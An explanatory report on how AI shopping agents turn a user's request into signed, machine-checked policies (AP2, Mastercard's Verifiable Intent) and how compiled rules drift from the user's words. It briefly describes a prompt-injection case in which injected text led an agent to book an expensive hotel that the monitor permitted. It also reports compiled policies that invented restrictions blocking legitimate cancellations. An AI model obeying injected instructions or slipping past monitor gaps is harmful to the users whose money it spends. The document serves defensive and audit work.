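# Compiled Policy or Original Instruction: Which Record Governs in AI Agent Audits and Disputes

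## From a request to an enforced policy: the records an agent leaves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, sending a message or paying for goods, and other software carries them out. People tell agents what to do in ordinary language, which is convenient but somewhat risky. The model can misread a request, and attackers can hide their own instructions in a web page or email, an attack called prompt injection. One response is to add separate software that checks each action against exact rules before it happens, instead of relying on the model's good behaviour.

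*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component and puts the protection in a *reference monitor*, a program outside the model that permits or rejects actions according to a policy. Operating systems have worked this way for decades, but the rules are harder to obtain for an agent. An Android app has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions once and show them to the user at installation. An agent's job changes with every request, so its rules have to change too, and they come mainly from what the user said. Increasingly, a language model translates the user's request into those rules.

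Two texts then describe what the agent is allowed to do. The *original instruction*, or "the words", is what the user typed or said, plus any conversation needed to understand it. The *compiled policy*, or "the policy", is the set of machine-checkable rules that a language model produces from the words. Producing these rules is called *compilation*. When someone later questions what the agent did, the two texts may not match.

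### The ticket request and its policy

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases that agents make. Its first version describes a user who wants concert tickets but will be away from the screen when they go on sale. The request, slightly adapted, is: "Buy two tickets for this show from this seller as soon as they go on sale. My budget is $1,000, and we want to sit as close to the stage as possible."

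A language model might compile that into five lines:

```
quantity:  exactly 2
event:     the named show
seller:    the named seller
total:     at most $1,000, including fees
expires:   when the sale closes
```

The lines follow the kinds of limit that AP2 v0.2 defines. Its *Checkout Mandate* covers permitted sellers, acceptable items and exact quantities, and its *Payment Mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the dates. A program can test a shopping cart against each limit and return yes or no.

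Closeness to the stage has gone. Two seats in the back row for $640 satisfy all five lines, and so do two seats near the front for $900. AP2's standard list of limits has no entry for a preference of this kind, although implementers may define new ones. It is also not obvious how firm the wish was. AP2's own document gives the request twice, once with the user hoping to be as close as possible and once with the user telling the agent to "make sure we're close to the main stage". The second sounds like a condition. (The hurry in "as soon as they go on sale" has also gone: an agent that bought in the last hour of the sale would pass.)

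The budget, on the other hand, is more exact in the policy than in the user's request. The user mentioned $1,000 but not fees. The policy counts fees, so two tickets at $480 each plus $90 in total fees come to $1,050 and fail the check. That reading is sensible because the total is what leaves the user's account, but a user who had the ticket price in mind would have wanted those seats.

The permission also has an expiry, which the user never asked for. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish the task. This is sensible because others can misuse an open permission to spend money. But if the seller releases a few returned seats a week after the sale closes, the permission will have expired and the agent cannot buy them.

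A *divergence* is an action for which the policy and a reasonable reading of the request lead to different decisions. Several are possible with the five lines, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake.

Compilation methods vary widely. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a language model draft rules in Cedar, a language for authorization policies, and then submits the draft to two critics. One is ordinary code that looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The other is a language model that judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. The input is the agent's standing instructions and tool definitions, which resemble a house rulebook more than a shopper's request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also allows an off-the-shelf model to do the translation, this time into the logic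 language Datalog, and calls for a check that every requirement in the text has at least one rule. That check should reveal the missing stage. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a more cautious system, Omega, in which the agent's provider writes a policy with blanks, the user supplies the values, and a conventional compiler turns the result into enforceable rules. A form with blanks for quantity, seller and price would be hard to mistranslate, but it would have no place for the stage unless the provider had thought to include one.

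### The records, in order

The words and the policy are two of the seven records that a purchase like this one can leave. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and explain why all seven would be useful. They say people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human *principal* (the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts), the action should stay within what that principal delegated, and the principal should be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all of this.

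| Record | In the ticket example | Who writes it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and conversation | The request, and any messages that explain it | The user, with the agent's replies in between | The user and the agent's provider |
| Playback | The agent's restatement of the request | The agent | The user, and sometimes the seller |
| Policy | The five lines | The agent's language model | The agent's provider, the user at approval, and each party that checks part of it |
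| Approval | The user's "yes" before leaving | The approval screen, when the user accepts | The agent, and the parties that rely on the approval |
| Enforcement decision | Pass or fail for a particular cart | The software that makes the check | Whoever runs that software |
| Action | Two particular seats at a particular price | The seller and the agent | The user, the agent and the seller; payment companies see the payee and the amount |
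| Receipt | Order confirmed, payment taken | The seller and its payment processor | The agent, and for the payment also the wallet provider and card network |

The user writes very little of these records. The first record, the user's request, depends on the conversation around it, because a phrase like "this show" may refer to something three messages earlier. Most parties to the purchase never receive that record. AP2's first version aims to protect the content of users' prompts, and v0.2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The seller and the card network therefore see the request only after a model has rewritten it.

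*Playback* is the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language, shown to the user for approval. It might read, "I'll buy two tickets to the July show, spending up to $1,000 in total, as near the stage as I can get." This example includes the wish to be near the stage, which is missing from the policy, so playback can differ from the policy as well as from the user's words. AP2's first version puts the playback inside a *mandate*, a signed digital record of what the user has authorized the agent to buy or pay, and sends it to the seller.

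From this point on, the records depend on two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. The holder of a secret key computes a *digital signature* from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed this exact text. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value that an algorithm computes from a whole text, so that any change to the text almost certainly gives a different value. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a digital signature as providing proof of origin, proof that the data are intact, and "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. NIST compares a hash to a fingerprint of the file or message. Neither tool tests whether the text accurately represents what it describes.

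*Approval* is the recorded act by which the user accepts a playback, a policy or a final purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* give the steps for a user who will be absent later. The agent assembles the limits and passes them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code without a language model. The screen displays the limits, confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and obtains consent. A key belonging to either the user or the agent's provider then signs the mandate. If the key is the provider's, the signature amounts to the provider vouching that the user agreed.

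When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart and the seller signs it. The agent then signs a second, specific mandate with its own key, tying this cart to the limits the user approved. It presents the payment part to the wallet provider that holds the user's card details, which checks the amount and the payee and issues a payment token. It presents the purchase part to the seller, who checks the items, the quantity and the seller's own name against the list. AP2 has the agent disclose only the limits each check requires, so nobody in this chain needs to see the whole policy. Other designs, such as Omega, put the check in one place. Omega keeps tamper-evident logs of the agent's actions and of each policy decision for use in audits.

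AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires a signed receipt whether a mandate is accepted or rejected. The receipt contains the mandate's hash and, if the check failed, an error code. Anyone who has both the receipt and the mandate can confirm that they belong together. The hash links the receipt to the mandate, and through it to the limits the user approved, but not to what the user typed.

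In AP2's concert example, the seller has some freedom in how to fill the request. It may find three kinds of seat that qualify and ask the user to come back and pick one. The user then approves an exact cart, and the earlier policy matters much less. Or the seller may supply the cheapest tickets that qualify.

### What "authoritative" can mean

Someone who asks which of these records is authoritative may be asking any of three questions, and the answers need not match.

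The software enforces the policy, because a reference monitor tests rules and has no access to what the user meant. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* states that if the policy leaves out a condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user's instructions intended, and describes checking this as an open research problem.

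Which record is the best evidence depends on which event is in doubt. For where the seats were, the seller's signed cart is better evidence than the user's original words or the policy, since both date from before the purchase. For what the user asked for, the best evidence is the user's words, and for what the user agreed to, it is the approval together with a copy of what the screen displayed. These records can all be accurate even when they seem to conflict. If a bug in the monitor lets through a $1,040 purchase that the policy forbids, the log shows a pass and the receipt confirms that the money moved.

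Contracts, card network rules and law determine which record binds the parties, and engineering can't settle the question. The *governing record* is the one used to decide whether an action was authorized when the records disagree. AP2 mostly doesn't address which record governs. Its first version includes a table of evidence for common disputes but warns that each payment network will set its own liability terms. Version 0.2 puts dispute resolution outside its scope and claims only that verified mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw.

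### Audits and disputes

The purpose of the inquiry matters too. An audit checks whether the system worked as it should. One definition in NIST's *audit* entry is an independent examination of records and activities to assess a system's controls and its compliance with established policies. An auditor may look at thousands of purchases, doesn't need to find anyone who lost money, and normally ends with a list of things to fix. In a dispute, opposing sides disagree about who should bear the loss on one transaction, and an *adjudicator*, which may be a card network, a bank, an arbitrator or a court, decides.

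An auditor who checks the $640 purchase of back-row seats against the policy finds nothing wrong, because the agent bought two tickets to the right show from the right seller, under budget and in time. Checking the policy against the user's original words shows that it left out the wish to sit close to the stage, and perhaps that the same omission occurred in every concert request that month. The user wants the $640 back, and the seller answers that it delivered two valid tickets. Under AP2's first version, the adjudicator is supposed to decide whether the user approved the final cart and whether the seller delivered what the user requested. But this user was away and never saw a cart. The user approved a set of limits, and "what the user requested" could mean those limits, the playback or the sentence about sitting close to the stage.

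In the opposite case, the monitor refused the $1,050 tickets, so a card network has no charge to reverse, but the user may still have missed the concert. If the user meant $1,000 before fees, an auditor who compares the refusal with the conversation could count the refusal as a failure of the system.

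## How the policy comes to differ from the words

A policy can differ from the words in only two ways. It is *over-wide* if it permits an action that a reasonable reading of the words excludes, and *over-narrow* if it forbids an action that such a reading allows. One policy can have both faults. The five-line policy for the concert tickets allows the agent to buy back-row seats while better ones are still on sale, and it blocks the purchase of returned seats a week after the sale closes.

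A compiled policy can differ from the original instruction even when each of its rules looks fine on its own. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a company that lets finance managers pay invoices only during business hours and only after approval, except that a manager on the corporate network can skip the approval. A natural translation has two rules. One lets managers pay approved invoices during business hours, and the other lets them pay invoices from the corporate network. The second rule should waive only the approval, but it has no condition on the time of day, so a manager in the office at 11 p.m. can pay any invoice.

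### The borderline region

Every action either passes or fails the compiled policy's rules. Whether the original instruction allows an action can be less clear, because reasonable people can read the same request differently and most requests leave things out.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the policy two bounds. The *floor* is a set of actions that the policy must permit, and the *ceiling* is the most that it may permit. An action that the text leaves open lies inside the ceiling but outside the floor, so the policy can permit or deny it without contradicting the text. The same idea works for W. Its floor is the set of actions that are acceptable on every reasonable reading, and its ceiling is the set that are acceptable on at least one. The borderline region consists of the actions between the two.

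The $1,050 tickets belong in the borderline region because the user never said whether the $1,000 included fees. A parking pass that the venue sells alongside the tickets belongs there too, because the user asked for two tickets but didn't say that the agent could buy nothing else. Vatsa and colleagues' system stops to ask a reviewer, either a person or another model, whether a list of permitted things is complete. If it is, the floor and the ceiling coincide, leaving no borderline region. The document in their worked example settles this with a sentence denying every request that the document does not describe, but a person talking to a shopping agent is unlikely to add such a sentence.

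A compiled policy must either allow or forbid each borderline action. The choice may well be sensible, but the log records only the result. It shows the same failure for a $1,050 cart as for a $4,000 cart, although the user clearly ruled out only the $4,000 one. A reader sees a firm limit of $1,000 including fees and could easily conclude that the user set it.

### What changes in translation

The simplest change is the omission from the policy of a requirement stated in the words. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) use language models to translate written access rules into Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent software. They report that the models silently drop qualifiers such as "for their team" or "when assigned".

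People also leave things out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports tests on a customer-service benchmark whose airline rules allow agents only one tool call at a time. The researchers' Datalog version omits this rule. Agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of turns with tool use when enforcement was off, and in 34.0% when it was on. Omitting a restriction like this one makes a policy too permissive, while omitting a permission or exception makes it too strict.

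An invention is a condition or permission that nothing in the words supports. Some inventions are deliberate. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* compiles 88 written rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar, then has a model add rules taken from the program code of the agent's tools. Nobody could have derived these extra rules from the written ones. In replayed test runs, they accounted for 917 of the 2,758 times a rule denied an action, or about a third. This count is possible only because the paper labels each rule with its origin.

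A vague term in the instruction often becomes exact in the policy. "Close to the stage" might become "rows 1 to 20", so that a seat in row 20 passes even if the view is bad, while any seat in row 21 fails. The vagueness can also move outside the policy. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a restriction to business hours can appear in the policy as a yes-or-no value that the company's application supplies with each request. The policy is then exact, but what counts as business hours depends on the application.

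Preferences are harder to preserve because they rank actions, while a policy only allows or forbids them. The back-row seats are a fine purchase if nothing nearer is available for under $1,000, but a bad one if row 5 is on sale for $900. To apply the user's preference, the software would need to compare the cart with everything else on offer, which a rule that checks only the cart can't do.

Cedar also keeps no memory between requests, so on its own it cannot enforce a rule like "don't book the hotel until you have the tickets". Vatsa and colleagues tested their system on 316 access requests they derived from three collections of real requirements. The vocabulary it generated could express 270 of them, and they attribute some of the other 46 failures to muddled source documents.

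*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes an incident that shows how an attacker can exploit such a gap. A simulated user wanted the highest-rated hotel in Paris under a price ceiling for certain dates. Injected text told the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The researchers had written the policy in advance for many kinds of task, and it checked neither price nor rating. In three of 4,745 attacked runs, the agent made the attacker's booking and the monitor allowed it.

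Other errors occur when the policy leaves out context from the conversation around a request. If "this show" meant the July date but the policy records only the name of the tour, the policy also allows tickets for September. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe a similar error, where "the assigned nurse" becomes anyone with the role of nurse. In Vatsa and colleagues' example, a musician shares an unreleased album with "band members". If the policy treats "band member" as a job title, a member of any band can download the album.

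Finally, the user may change the request after compilation. Suppose the user writes ten minutes later, "Actually, make it three, my sister is coming." A policy that still requires exactly two tickets now forbids the purchase the user wants and permits the one they no longer want. The hand-written airline policy has a similar weakness. It requires the customer's confirmation before a booking or change, but any earlier "yes" in the conversation counts, whichever reservation it was about. A customer who agrees to a change and then has second thoughts is therefore still treated as having confirmed.

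### How often it happens

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* defines two checks on a translated policy. *Coverage* means that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule, so an omitted requirement fails this check. *Faithfulness* means that the text justifies every rule, so an invented rule fails it.

The paper's translation pipeline splits the airline's text into numbered requirements, and each Datalog rule must cite the requirement it came from. A model that cannot see the original text then describes each rule in ordinary language, and the pipeline compares that description with the requirement. The pipeline also revises the policy until its decisions on a set of recorded conversations match those of a language-model judge, except where the judge turns out to be wrong.

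The researchers ran this pipeline five times and tested each resulting policy on three new tasks, with five trials per task. Two of the five policies passed all 15 trials, as the hand-written policy did, and the worst passed ten. Seven of the eight failures across all 75 trials came from one task, in which the policy blocked a cancellation it should have allowed. Two invented conditions caused these blocks. One required the customer to give a reason for every cancellation, although under the airline's text the reason matters only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The other required the customer's latest message to contain the confirmation.

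All five policies had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. According to the paper, this was because the recorded conversations contained three attempted cancellations and the judge had labelled all three as violations. A policy that forbids every cancellation matches that record. Tracing rules to requirements would not have helped much either, since the airline's text does contain a requirement about reasons, which the translation applied too broadly. This experiment is better at detecting invented restrictions than missing ones, because a missing restriction makes a trial fail only if the agent attempts the forbidden action.

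Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy looked at omissions more directly. They took 372 access-control statements from an existing research collection and had a Claude model translate each one both with a single prompt and with a pipeline that first extracts who may do what, to which resource and under which conditions, then generates and repairs the code. They counted a policy as correct only if it compiled, satisfied a style checker, and passed tests covering both requests it should allow and requests it should refuse.

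The pipeline produced a correct policy for 50.3% of the statements, and the single prompt for 15.3%. Most of that gap arose because the single prompt gave no usable policy for 295 of the 372 statements. On the 77 statements where both methods produced code, 90.9% of the pipeline's policies and 74.0% of the single prompt's were correct.

They conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the text, not writing the code. The overall scores only partly support this, because some of the failures are just matters of style. The breakdown of errors is more persuasive, although the numbers are tiny. All 77 policies produced with the single prompt compiled, but they left out the ownership condition (such as "their own records") for three of the five statements that had one, the status condition (such as "pending") for four of nine, and an effective prohibition for five of eight.

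Neither method invented any input fields, but this measure counts only fields that don't exist. It would not have counted the airline policy's needless demand for a reason, which used existing fields.

Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the interpretation claim. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 one attempt at each of 375 written requirements. The models' policies were valid Cedar in 97.9% and 100% of cases, respectively, but only 33.6% and 30.7% were correct, meaning that they passed every formal check for the requirement, usually about seven. Some checks test for actions in P minus W and others for actions in W minus P. The models passed roughly 70% of individual checks, but a single failure makes a policy incorrect. Writing valid code is still an obstacle for weaker models. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote valid Cedar less than half the time,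 even with extra guidance on syntax.

Vatsa and colleagues compared generated policies with reference policies in 200 cases. A single request to GPT-6-Luna produced a policy that permitted exactly the same actions as the reference in 132 cases (66%). Their own system, using the same model, did so in 178. It also produced 19 policies that were complete but wrong, all of which passed the system's own checks because the mistake was in the target that the checks used. The target required the policy to permit something the reference forbids in 16 of these cases, ruled out something the reference permits in two, and did both in one.

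The balance between omissions and inventions varies widely by task. *Intent Engine* (2026) reports results on translating 716 requests about computing services into exact performance targets. With plain prompting, the rate of unsupported constraints was 30.5%, and the rate of missing or wrong values was 19.6%. The paper's full system removed most of the unsupported constraints, cutting their rate to 0.8%, but many missing or wrong values remained, at a rate of 7.7%.

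*Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) examined 40 faulty mobile-robot policies that had passed the system's checks. Six omitted a restriction the user had requested, such as a no-go zone or an order to keep away from people. The paper singles out these six for review because they weaken the user's limits. Added restrictions, by contrast, may cause a detour or block a route.

Some accuracy figures look better because they count decisions instead of whole policies, though a policy that answers 85% of requests correctly is still wrong. *Reparo* (2026) ran test requests against generated policies and compared the answers with the expected ones. Agreement was 98–99.6% for OpenFGA, 82–87% for Cedar and 76–80% for Rego, and was lower in the languages whose decisions depend on more conditions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 38 studies of specification and enforcement and found none with a rate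 of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to a shopping agent. Every study used a stand-in for W, such as a reference policy, a set of tests or another model's judgement, and none asked the writer of a request what they had meant. The texts are also tidier than ordinary speech. Zhou and colleagues excluded requirements that depend on unrecorded history, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy kept only statements with a clear subject, action and resource. But a request for two concert tickets has fewer interacting conditions than a company's payment rules, so it may be easier to translate. Even so, the results show that a valid policy is not good evidence of what the user said.

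### What an auditor can see in the policy alone

Suppose an auditor has the ticket policy and the enforcement log but not the conversation.

| Change | What the policy contains | What the auditor can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing | Nothing, unless similar policies have a line that this one lacks |
| Invention | An extra condition or permission | A line to ask about, and perhaps a run of refusals |
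| Hardened term | An exact number or list | A precise limit that looks like the user's own |
| Lost preference | Nothing, or a threshold in its place | Nothing, or a precise limit |
| Lost context | A name or role that is wrong or too broad | A properly formed reference to something real |
| Missed correction | The earlier version of the request | A valid approval with no hint that it is out of date |

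Omissions are the worst case because they can't be detected by examining the policy alone. Suppose a ticket-buying policy should have conditions for the show, the seller, the quantity, the budget and the distance from the stage. If the last condition is left out, the policy is identical to a perfect translation of the instructions of someone who didn't care where they sat.

An invented condition is easier to find than an omitted one because it exists as a line of text, and an auditor can ask where it came from. It can also cause refusals that appear in the log. The airline's unnecessary requirement for a reason was discovered because legitimate cancellations kept failing. The missing rule about one tool call at a time caused no refusals. A monitor records results only for the rules it has, so a turn with three simultaneous calls looks normal in the log.

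Some omissions look like caution. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that a model asked to prohibit something often writes a line that makes refusal the default but omits the prohibition. For the sentence "contractors may not view payroll files", the resulting policy would compile, pass the style checker and appear strict. But if another rule lets all staff view those files, nothing in the policy would stop a contractor from viewing them.

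Formal analysis of the policy can find contradictions and rules that never apply, but it can miss differences between the policy and the original instruction. The rule "any member of any band may download the album" is consistent, even if the instruction was meant to be narrower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a checker working from a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan.

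An auditor gains little by asking a model to explain the policy in plain language. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models can explain a policy consistently and still fail to reconstruct an equivalent one. Even a flawless explanation would omit any instruction lost in compilation. Checking coverage or faithfulness requires comparing the policy with the user's original words, so an auditor needs access to them.

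## What current agent standards put under signature

An auditor can compare a policy with the user's words only if somebody has kept those words. Two published formats, Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, specify in detail which records of an agent's purchase should be signed. Both companies have contributed their formats to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. Its payments working group will develop the formats further, so the details below may change.

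Neither version of AP2 requires anyone to sign the user's original instruction. The first version has the user sign a paraphrase of the instruction, and the second has the user sign only the limits that an agent derived from it.

### AP2's first version: a signed paraphrase

The first version of AP2 treats a purchase differently depending on whether the user is present. If so, the seller draws up a *Cart Mandate* with the exact items, price and delivery address, and the user signs it.

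A user who will be away has no cart to look at, so the shopping agent writes an *Intent Mandate* for the user to sign in advance. The mandate can specify acceptable payment methods, product categories or exact product codes, whether the purchase must be refundable, and when the permission expires. It can also contain the playback, in a field AP2 calls "Prompt Playback".

The user therefore signs a sentence that they did not write. This still has some value, since a good playback would at least tell the seller about the stage. But suppose the agent writes "two good seats" and the user, in a hurry, approves it with a fingerprint. The seller can later argue that a back-row seat with a clear view is a good seat. The signature is valid, and nothing in the mandate shows that the user had asked for something more specific.

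When the user was absent, an adjudicator who checks the signed mandates gets the agent's account of the user's instructions, although the first version describes this evidence as giving access to "the specific instructions which led to the purchase".

It can be hard to tell a user's original words from an agent's paraphrase, as a sample message in the documentation shows. The message is from AP2's extension for Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to exchange messages, and the text field of its Intent Mandate reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". This sounds like a person talking, but the developers may have imagined the agent either copying the prompt or paraphrasing it in the user's voice, and no field records which it did. The docs.rs documentation for a Rust library that reproduces the same data types describes the text as "confirmed by the user", which fits both readings.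 The seller also lacks the context to know what "my size" means.

The sample has five other fields: whether the user must confirm the cart, the permitted merchants, the permitted product codes, refundability and the expiry time. It has no field for a price or a signature, although the sample Cart Mandate has a field for the merchant's signature and the sample Payment Mandate has one for the user's authorization. According to the documentation on docs.rs, an unsigned Intent Mandate must require the user to confirm the cart. The sample turns that confirmation off, so under this rule the user must have signed somewhere that the sample does not show.

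This part was probably unfinished, since the first version's roadmap leaves support for absent users to a later release. AP2's design included the signed paraphrase, but its sample data did not yet implement it.

The paraphrase can also grow when a seller is unsure what the user wants. The seller may send back questions, and the answers can go into an updated Intent Mandate, which then mixes what the agent took from the first conversation with what it took from the second.

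### A budget that stays out of the mandate

Google published demonstration code with the first version, including a shopping agent. *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol) (2025)* (ArthurChiao, 2025) reproduces the developers' instructions for that agent. One instruction is "Do not include any user guidance on price in the intent mandate." The agent should instead use the price to filter its product recommendations. The same ban appears in the instructions for the summary shown to the user, which opens with a notice that the merchant will receive this information.

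The instructions give no reason, but the notice suggests one. A seller who reads "up to $1,000" has little reason to mention the $640 seats. (The first version of AP2 isn't consistent about this. It also imagines a shopper who offers to pay 20% more for a jacket in green, an agent that writes the offer into a signed Intent Mandate, and a seller that answers with a higher price.)

In a log from the demonstration, the agent sent the merchant a mandate with the description "espresso coffee maker". The mandate listed no merchants or product codes, required the product to be refundable, and expired after a day. The merchant's agent returned three carts, at $89.99, $249 and $599.99. The mandate would have been the same whether the shopper had a limit of $100 or no limit.

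The gap does little harm in that demonstration because the user is present and must confirm the cart. A shopper who wanted to spend $100 would see the $599.99 price and decline.

This would matter a great deal if the user were absent, because the limit would exist only in the conversation and the model's own filtering unless another record included it. An agent that paid $1,400 for two seats beside the stage would have bought what the mandate described. AP2 includes over-budget purchases among the errors that comparing the mandate with the cart should reveal, but here the two would match, so the user would have to produce the chat to show the limit.

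The developers asked for this omission, unlike the ones that researchers have measured in compiled policies. None of this agent's mandates would include a budget, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model kept leaving it out by mistake.

Other developers include the user's original instruction in the mandate. In *Agent Authorization*, a demonstration by the company Proof, a shopper types "Find me a 4-season backpacking tent from Summit Co under $500". The resulting AP2-style mandate repeats that sentence exactly in a field named `prompt_summary`, alongside structured fields for the category (camping gear), the merchant's website and the $500 limit.

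This record is much easier to audit. The category would allow a camping stove, but the sentence makes it obvious that a stove is wrong, so anyone who holds the mandate can see where the policy is too broad. The field's name is the weak point, because a "summary" may or may not be verbatim. A reader of another mandate from the same system could not assume that the text was what the user typed.

### AP2's second version: signed limits

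Google released AP2 v0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The main addition was support for purchases while the user is away. Google gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. It describes these purchases as "based on pre-authorized user instructions", but in v0.2 the user approves a set of limits.

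These limits, or constraints, go into *open mandates*, which are permissions not yet tied to a particular purchase. Each open mandate contains the public key of the one agent that may use it. The agent later signs *closed mandates* for one exact cart and payment. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it is based on, so nobody can later pair the purchase with a less restrictive one.

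AP2's *Agent Authorization* gives the rules for checking a closed mandate against its open mandate. Any value fixed in the open mandate must appear unchanged in the closed one, and the closed mandate must satisfy every constraint. If the verifier doesn't recognize a constraint, the constraint fails.

The mandates use SD-JWT, a signed data format that lets the holder withhold individual values without invalidating the signature. The agent can show a seller that the seller is on the approved list without revealing the other names.

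All of this is strong evidence of what happened after the open mandate existed, but the chain starts too late to cover compilation, which AP2 leaves out of scope. No rule requires the agent to keep or hash the request, or to show that the constraints follow from it.

The security notes in AP2's documentation assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and they tell implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. That includes the shopping agent, which drafts the text that the user approves. The two safeguards against signing a bad draft are the Trusted Surface, which displays the draft without using a language model, and the user who reads it. They should work fairly well against a draft that adds an unknown seller or raises the price limit, but they work less well against one that leaves something out, because the user has to notice that the stage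 isn't on the screen.

The AP2 v0.2 documentation still requires playback when the user will be absent at the time of purchase. The agent must restate what it thinks it should buy, and the user must approve the restatement. In the first version, the mandates had a field for this restatement, and the user signed it. The v0.2 mandates have no such field, so the restatement appears during the conversation but need not be kept afterward.

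### Searching the v0.2 mandates for free text

AP2's standard constraints leave very little room for ordinary language. AP2 defines two for the Checkout Mandate, covering merchants and items, and eight for the Payment Mandate. The eight cover the payee, the amount, the dates, how often the agent may reuse the permission, the total budget over repeated payments, the payment instrument (such as a particular card), the services that may start a payment on the user's behalf, and the open Checkout Mandate that the payment belongs to.

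The remaining free text consists of the merchant's name, the title of each item, the names of payment services, and a description of the payment instrument, such as "Card ••••4242". That description is only for display. The seller matches items by their identifiers, so the check does not use their titles.

The Payment Mandate also has an open-ended field, `risk_data`, for risk signals that the Trusted Surface collects. AP2 doesn't define its contents, so an implementer could put the user's prompt there, but nobody else would know to look for it. Receipts have a field for a readable explanation of an error, but this doesn't help establish what the user asked for.

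The ticket buyer left open whether the agent could add extra items. Under the rule for items, a cart passes only if the quantities match exactly and it contains nothing else. Two tickets plus a parking pass would fail, even if the user would have welcomed the parking.

The same rule can partly preserve the wish to sit near the stage. Because the constraint lists acceptable items by identifier, an agent that knew the seating plan could list only the front blocks, and the user would approve titles such as "Block A" and "Block B". This excludes the back row but loses the preference for row 1 over row 12. The agent would also need to know the identifiers before the sale opens, and the seller may not have published them by then.

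AP2's worked example shows how little of a shopper's request can remain in the signed mandates. One pair of open mandates permits a single item, "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", from one merchant for up to $200 within an hour. The item's identifier includes a women's size 9. The mandates would be the same whether the shopper asked for precisely this shoe or asked for something gold to wear to a wedding and accepted the agent's first suggestion. The signing key is labeled as the agent provider's, so in this example other parties have only the provider's word that the user approved.

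A copy of the original instruction can help reveal errors even in the numbers. The schema for the payment range requires a whole number of cents, so $1,000 should appear as 100000. But the example beside it has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed the example might write 1000 and authorize only $10. The mandate would be correctly signed, but every ticket purchase would fail, and the quickest way to find the error would be to compare the mandate with the "$1,000" the user had typed.

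The text shown on screen raises a similar problem. The Trusted Surface is supposed to display the mandate's contents, but in one approval method in AP2's authorization document, the example request has separate parts for the mandates and the confirmation screen text, which describes an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" at $150. AP2 treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, but here that is true only if the two parts match. An adjudicator would therefore also want a copy of the screen text.

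Developers can extend the format, and they might try to restore the words of the original instruction in two ways. The first is to add a new constraint. AP2 requires every new constraint to have an algorithm that decides whether a purchase satisfies it, and "as close to the stage as possible" has no obvious algorithm that a seller could run on one cart. A seller who did not recognize the constraint would also have to reject the purchase. The second is to store the text in an additional property, which the authorization document permits for new types of mandate. Nobody would have to enforce this property, but without an agreed name and meaning for it, each company would implement it differently, and a seller would not know whether it held a quotation or a summary.

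The change from the first version to v0.2 helps because an ordinary program can decide whether a price is below a limit, but not whether shoes are "cool". Sellers bear part of the disadvantage. Under the first version, a seller could read the playback, realize that three kinds of seat might qualify, and ask. Under v0.2, a seller can still call the user back by returning an error, but it has less information to suggest that it should.

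### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard announced its format, developed with Google, in March 2026. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the record "captures the consumer's specific instructions". The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), makes the narrower claim that the format provides cryptographic evidence that an agent acted within the scope a human user delegated.

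The format has up to three layers, and each layer names the key that signs the next.

Layer 1 identifies the user. The credential provider, the company that vouches for the user's card, signs a record that connects an email address and the last four digits of the card number to a key on the user's device. The record lasts about a year and contains nothing about any particular purchase.

Layer 2 records what the user authorized. In "immediate" mode, which has no third layer, the user reviews the final cart and payment and signs them with the device key. The agent only forwards the signed result, which is valid for about 15 minutes. In "autonomous" mode, the user signs constraints and the public key of the agent that may act within them. This permission is valid for 24 hours to 30 days.

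Layer 3 exists only in the autonomous mode and records what the agent chose. The agent signs one part for the payment network, with the final payment values, and another for the merchant, with the final checkout. Both are valid for about five minutes. They share an identifier, so an investigator can later confirm that they belong to one purchase even though neither recipient needed to see the other's part.

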